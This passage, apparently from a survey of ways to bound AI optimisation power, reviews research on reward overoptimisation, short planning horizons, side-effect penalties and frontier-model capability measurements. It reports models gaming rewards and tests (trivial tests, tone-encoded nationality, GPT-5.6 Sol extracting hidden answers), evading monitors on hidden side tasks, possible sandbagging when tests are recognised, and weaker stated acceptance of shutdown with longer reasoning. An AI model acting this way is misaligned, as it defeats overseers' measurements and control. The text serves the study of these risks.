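These curves assume that errors in the reward grow gradually as the policy moves away from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where this assumption fails. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error, the true value may be no higher than before training.

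Suppose the original policy produces an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy does so with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves the same, which adds at least 10 points to its average score. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy produces such an error one time in 100 and diverges from the original by 0.08 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does so one time in 100,000 and diverges by only 0.00015 nats, so a limit on divergence would hardly restrict it, although the gain is still at least 10 points. If errors above $t$ instead had probability $e^{-t}$ under the original policy, which is a light tail, the same change with $t = 1{,}000$ would produce a divergence of 9.9 nats.

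Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can make the true value as high as one likes. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats, while gaining only two or three hundredths of a point.

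So the failure they prove possible didn't appear in the reward models they tested. They tested only two, though, and the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues also point out that training might never find the low-divergence policies in their theorem. They still expect that a fixed cap on KL divergence could fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy already at the cap can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. Limiting the range of the reward would prevent this, since no single exploit could then add much to the score.

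### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

KL divergence penalises rare actions only weakly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence instead, and they apply it to the situations that a policy reaches as well as to its actions. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits counting for less. The divergence from the base policy is

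$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million action, a policy with the same KL divergence as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could choose that action 38% of the time. The quantiliser's chi-squared divergence is 99, and a policy limited to 99 can choose the action only about 1% of the time. The chi-squared limit is far tighter than the KL limit, but looser than the quantiliser's guarantee.

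It also comes with a guarantee about true reward. Suppose that under the base policy the proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ and the true reward $R$ have a correlation of $r$ and standard deviations of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and $\sigma_R$. If $\Delta \tilde{J}$ and $\Delta J$ are the new policy's average gains in proxy and true reward, then

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde{J}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

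With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a policy that gains 0.8 standard deviations of proxy reward must gain at least 0.25 standard deviations of true reward. If the divergence rises to 4 and the proxy gain only to 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer can estimate every term on the right side of the bound by checking how well the two rewards agree under ordinary behaviour. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive lower bound.

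Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on action probabilities alone can't give a guarantee of this kind in general. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy can learn to give slightly less of it at each step. Each action looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift does count against a limit on the states the policy reaches.

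They compared both kinds of penalty in four simulated environments and in language-model training. The table gives true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
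| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the language model, limits on actions and on states amount to the same thing, because each answer is a single action.)

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy it started from. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads onto the motorway. With the chi-squared penalty, policies improved on the base policy in all five environments. In the glucose environment, the gain was 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. It was 84% for traffic, but only 11% for the pandemic.

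These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward, something a designer who needs a proxy can't do. The chi-squared and state-based penalties, however, tended to work over a wider range of strengths than the usual KL penalty, so a poor guess at the strength would do less harm.

### Shortening the planning horizon

A designer can also limit how far ahead training rewards a policy for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this horizon to a single step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

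$$\text{ordinary:} \;\; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right], \qquad \text{MONA:} \;\; \max_\pi \; r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only where an overseer can see why each step is useful. It gains nothing from an early action whose only benefit is to make a later reward easier to exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a hidden set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because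 it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

The second environment was a simulated loan office. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It avoided the monitor's penalties and still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality. The MONA model scored roughly as high as possible without that information, and switching the nationality on an application left its score almost unchanged.

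The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon. With a perfect overseer, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task properly, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgement, agents with very short horizons could no longer do the task. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. This is direct evidence, in a toy setting, for the fourth condition of the original proposal, that some value of the bound is both safe and useful.

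The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The hidden signals about nationality came back, because the approval now depended on the outcome. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Nor is the horizon a perfectly reliable control. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

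Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can make good strategies harder to learn. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

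MONA limits the base optimiser's horizon, not a learned optimiser's. It removes training's incentive for multi-step cheating, but a network that already has long-term goals could still plan for them. A learned optimiser that wanted to preserve its goals might have a reason to win the overseer's approval at every step. The experiments don't test this, since the cheating in all three environments came from the reward.

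### Varying the length of reasoning

For reasoning models, the most obvious limit is the number of tokens they write before answering. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, examined reasoning length in nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one set of tests, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, from none to 16,384 tokens for some models. In the other, they let each model reason freely, sampled five answers to every question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

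On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Gema and colleagues therefore designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when it reasoned freely and the question contained five distractions. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led several models to give less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

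Some of these comparisons are stronger than others. When a model chooses its own length, an answer may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, so cutting it short might not help. The tests with requested budgets avoid that problem, but the models followed the requests only loosely, and the results don't show a single best length. In one such test, on logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer, so a cap at the first peak would have looked well chosen until someone tested a larger one.

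The best length also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before training, its accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning left it erratic. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning itself produced steady gains, up to 76.5% accuracy. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, but a cap of 40 tokens would be too low for most of the work people give reasoning models.

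Gema and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about safety, including whether they would accept being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71% to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on this task, and most models' answers to the other safety questions hardly changed with reasoning length.

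These answers are statements rather than actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. The result still matters for a cap on reasoning. Longer reasoning may have produced a worse attitude, which a cap would prevent, or it may have revealed something that didn't show in short answers, which a cap would only make harder to see. Either way, a developer who tests a model with short reasoning can't assume that the results will hold when users allow more. Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the whole range of reasoning lengths.

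### Penalising side effects in SafeLife

The main large-scale test of attainable utility preservation uses the SafeLife benchmark, which turns Conway's Game of Life into a game with goals. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, described avoiding side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said impact measures needed more research before they could handle such environments.

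Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested such a limit in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward ignored green patterns, and damage to these counted as a side effect. The penalty used only one auxiliary goal, which they did not choose for its relevance. The goal was to maximise a single number into which a network had learned to compress the agent's view of the grid.

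On the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 28% of the side effects of an unpenalised one and earned slightly more reward. On a task with cells that appear at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. On the removal task, it caused three quarters of the side effects and earned about the same reward. On a building task with more green patterns, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agents learn, which would explain why it sometimes increased their reward. The penalty might not increase the reward of an agent that already played perfectly.

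A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks without random cells. But on the task with random cells, the agent given this penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically, so the starting state is a poor baseline in a world that changes by itself.

Turner and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. At 0.1, their usual setting, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher settings, up to 5, it stopped moving. A motionless agent is safe by this measure but useless, so the useful range ended somewhere between 0.1 and 5.

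### Where the useful ranges were

| Proxy | Range tested | Gain | Loss | Safe and useful range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (Gao and colleagues) | Up to about 10 nats for best-of-$n$ | Stopping near the peak avoids the later fall in gold score | Some improvement, if the bound is too tight | Yes, but it moves with the reward model and the method |
| Chi-squared divergence (Laidlaw and colleagues) | At least a hundredfold range of penalty strengths | Better than the base policy in all five environments | From 14% to 89% of the possible improvement in three of them | Yes, but the researchers used the true reward to find it |
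| Planning horizon (Farquhar and colleagues) | One step to a full episode | Multi-step cheating disappeared | Lower measured reward, and strategies that no overseer would approve | Yes, in the grid world |
| Length of reasoning (Gema and colleagues) | None to 16,384 requested tokens | Fewer errors on some tasks, and fewer objections to shutdown from one model | Accuracy on some puzzles | No general range |
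| Attainable utility (Turner and colleagues) | Penalties from 0.1 to 5 | From 25% to 72% fewer side effects | Reward on one task, and all activity at high settings | Yes, for damage to green patterns |

The researchers could locate these ranges because they had a score that training didn't use, such as a gold reward model, a hidden set of tests or a count of damaged patterns. A designer without one would have to find the range on a smaller or simpler system and hope that it carries over. Gao and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that it might, since a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. But they compared only those two sizes, and they warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy. In SafeLife, side effects tended to increase as Turner and colleagues trained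 the agent on more environments, so a penalty strength that works in a few environments may be too weak for a more general system.

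## What measurements of frontier models show about such proxies

No AI developer appears to run a deployed model under a measured limit on its inner search. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, which would give outsiders a figure for that reasoning but would not limit it. Developers and outside evaluators mostly measure what a whole system can do, including its written reasoning and its tools. A designer who wanted to bound a frontier model's power would have to start from those measurements.

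### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measurement is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This is different from how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

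METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of completing it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and, for illustration, $\beta = 1$, a model completes 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. With ten independent attempts at a 48-hour task, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Capping the horizon at 12 hours would therefore not restrict a model to tasks of 12 hours or less.

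Horizons have grown so quickly that the tests no longer measure them well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

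An interval that wide would force the designer to set the limit well below the dangerous level. Suppose serious harm becomes possible at a horizon of 48 hours, and the designer again accepts a 1% chance that a model with that horizon passes. If the errors are roughly normal on a scale of doublings, the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. The highest acceptable reading is then about 10 hours, so Opus 4.6 would narrowly fail even if its true horizon were 12 hours.

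A time horizon also describes performance on a particular kind of task. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often involves other people and changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models' horizons on real research work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, a bound based on benchmark tasks could be looser than the benchmark results suggest. But horizons may not be shorter for every kind of harmful task. Breaking into a computer, for example, resembles a well-defined test task more than most office work does.

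### When the reading depends on the scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its task suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, without solving the task as intended. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

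| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in that row is very wide. By the same calculation as for Opus 4.6, errors of that size would lower the highest acceptable reading from 48 hours to about 52 minutes. That bound would allow o1, a model from 2024, but not GPT-5.

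METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. As a limit on power, it has a serious flaw. Of two equally capable models, the one that cheats more often would appear weaker, so developers who selected for a low reading would partly be selecting for cheating. Counting cheating as success removes that incentive but exaggerates what the model can do. Finding the answer to a two-week task in a hidden file shows that a model can find and exploit a weakness, which matters for safety, but not that it can do two weeks of work.

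METR believes that prompts and task instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model. In the end, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### When the reading depends on the surrounding software

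ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes information between it and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

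| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All 12 scores come from the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that had already made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once its reasoning carried over from turn to turn.

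The effort setting is an obvious thing for a designer to limit. With the Standard harness, moving it from maximum to none lowered Astra's score by 27.5 points, so a limit on effort would have looked effective. With the adapter, the score fell by only 1.9 points after the same change. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

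A limit on total computation, measured in tokens or cost, would have done no better, because the stronger system used fewer tokens and cost less. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves. If OpenAI can read that state, preserving it doesn't increase the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read it, planning could continue from one request to the next without any readable record.

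ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code. Astra wrote game-state models, search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. This is an example of the tool loophole, though people can at least read the programs Astra wrote.

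Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to the harness. A widely repeated claim set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the choice of harness explains only part of the difference. A bound therefore has to apply to a particular combination of model, harness and tools, and changing any of them requires a new measurement.

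### What models can do without writing anything down

Tests that forbid written reasoning come closest to measuring a hidden inner search, because the model has to do all its reasoning inside its forward passes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models with questions that link several facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down the first step.

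Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the questions that required linking two facts and 34% of those that required linking three. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% respectively. It did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Earlier researchers had found little of this ability, apart from answers that models had memorised or reached by shortcuts. Linking facts involves little search, since there are no competing plans to compare, but a model that plans silently would need to carry intermediate results in the same way.

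Models can sometimes do more if they have extra tokens to process, even meaningless ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted fixed sequences of irrelevant tokens before the answer in simple tasks such as multiplication. Many of the 13 models they tested became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. With the added tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while doing its main task as accurately as before.

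The cause of these gains is less clear. In one test on an open model, the gains remained even when the added tokens could not take in any information from the question, so the model could not have been using them to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gains to extra computation alone. They also don't claim that the effect would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic setting.

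Anthropic discusses the same effect in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026. It believes this computation must be almost entirely parallel, without the step-by-step progress that written reasoning allows. This is reassuring about long chains of reasoning but less so about search, which can run in parallel with few serial steps. If 100 extra tokens let a network examine 100 times as many candidates, they would add at most 6.6 bits of selection. Nobody has shown that models use extra tokens this way.

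Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview's time horizon on maths problems with and without written reasoning. The horizon was much longer with written reasoning, but the public version of the report gives no figures. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and performance didn't suffer. This suggests that, at least in maths, the exact wording didn't carry hidden information that the model needed. Anthropic concludes from such results that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the written reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated reasoning about it beyond what fits in one forward pass.

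In February, Anthropic had similarly judged that Claude Opus 4.6's unwritten reasoning was too weak to repeatedly reconstruct a complex sabotage plan without people noticing. This argument is strongest for long plans that the model must work out afresh each time. Some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a task, may need little serial reasoning, and Anthropic has not tested the full range of relevant tasks without written reasoning.

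A model could also keep a secret while reasoning in text. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while doing its main one. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded without detection about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change. It also disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. That may have taught the model to control what it writes, though Anthropic doesn't know how much effect it had.

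Unlike the measurements of Sokoban and chess networks, a time horizon without written reasoning is measured in human working time, so researchers can compare it with the whole system's horizon. A large gap between the two would mean that the model's most demanding work depends on text that people can monitor.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these readings rely on a model trying as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could probably tell that the secret-keeping tasks were tests, so it cannot rule out that the model deliberately did badly on them. A variant trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the main model, so reluctance to carry out the hidden task probably didn't cause the low scores.

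A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so monitoring its text alone can miss this. According to the Substack newsletter akulakov, the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's technical account of the model, gives a measurement. In about 29% of test sessions, the model's activations indicated that it recognised an evaluation, but its written output didn't.

A model that recognises a test may still try its best, but one that deliberately underperformed could distort a limit considerably. Suppose a model can complete 60% of 16-hour tasks, but recognises 29% of its tests and deliberately fails those. Its measured success rate would be about 43%, which would put its 50% horizon below 16 hours when the true horizon is above 16 hours.

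Using tests that resemble training tasks can reduce this risk. Anthropic considers it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could deliberately underperform on maths and software tests, because training had rewarded the model for doing well on similar tasks, but it is less sure about tests of sabotage. However, a model can learn to do well on a narrow kind of test without having the same ability elsewhere, which is why Anthropic tries to keep its alignment evaluations out of training.

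Further training can also make a change in the results hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It believes that testing a model before release can't settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Similarly, if a model's measured power drops after retraining, the model may have learned to hide its power rather than lost it.

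### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Capability thresholds are the closest practice to a limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards, for example by tightening security or restricting access. The original proposal requires $m(\theta) \le b$, whereas a threshold allows $m(\theta) > b$ but calls for a response. The safeguards restrict who can use the model and what it can reach, but do not weaken its inner search.

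A threshold still depends on measurement. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it had no reliable time horizon for the model. In February 2026, Anthropic had similar difficulty deciding whether Opus 4.6 needed the safeguards of its ASL-4 level for autonomous research, because the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that need.

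Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't meet the overall threshold for ASL-4 but described the case as a grey area. The decision rested mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. On one test of speeding up low-level code, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with new supporting software, more than twice its result with the standard set-up. The threshold for that test was 300-fold, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

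Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic still considered its threshold for AI research unmet but was less confident in that judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's subsequent examination of the company's internal data. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated gains in working speed as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

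thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check her assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A late or disputed judgement about a threshold delays the safeguards, but if the threshold is a limit on a learned optimiser, the system could have been running above the bound all along.

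The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold that is much easier to measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then, among other duties, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Like a parameter count, this figure is hard for a model to fake.

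However, training computation measures how much computation the base optimiser used, and is a poor guide to how much the trained network searches. Astra's training computation was the same whether it scored 62.7% or 99.9%. The link between computation and capability also changes over time. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. As developers get more capability from the same training computation, more powerful models can stay below a fixed threshold. Training computation is therefore better suited to deciding which models need closer testing, which is largely how the Act uses it.
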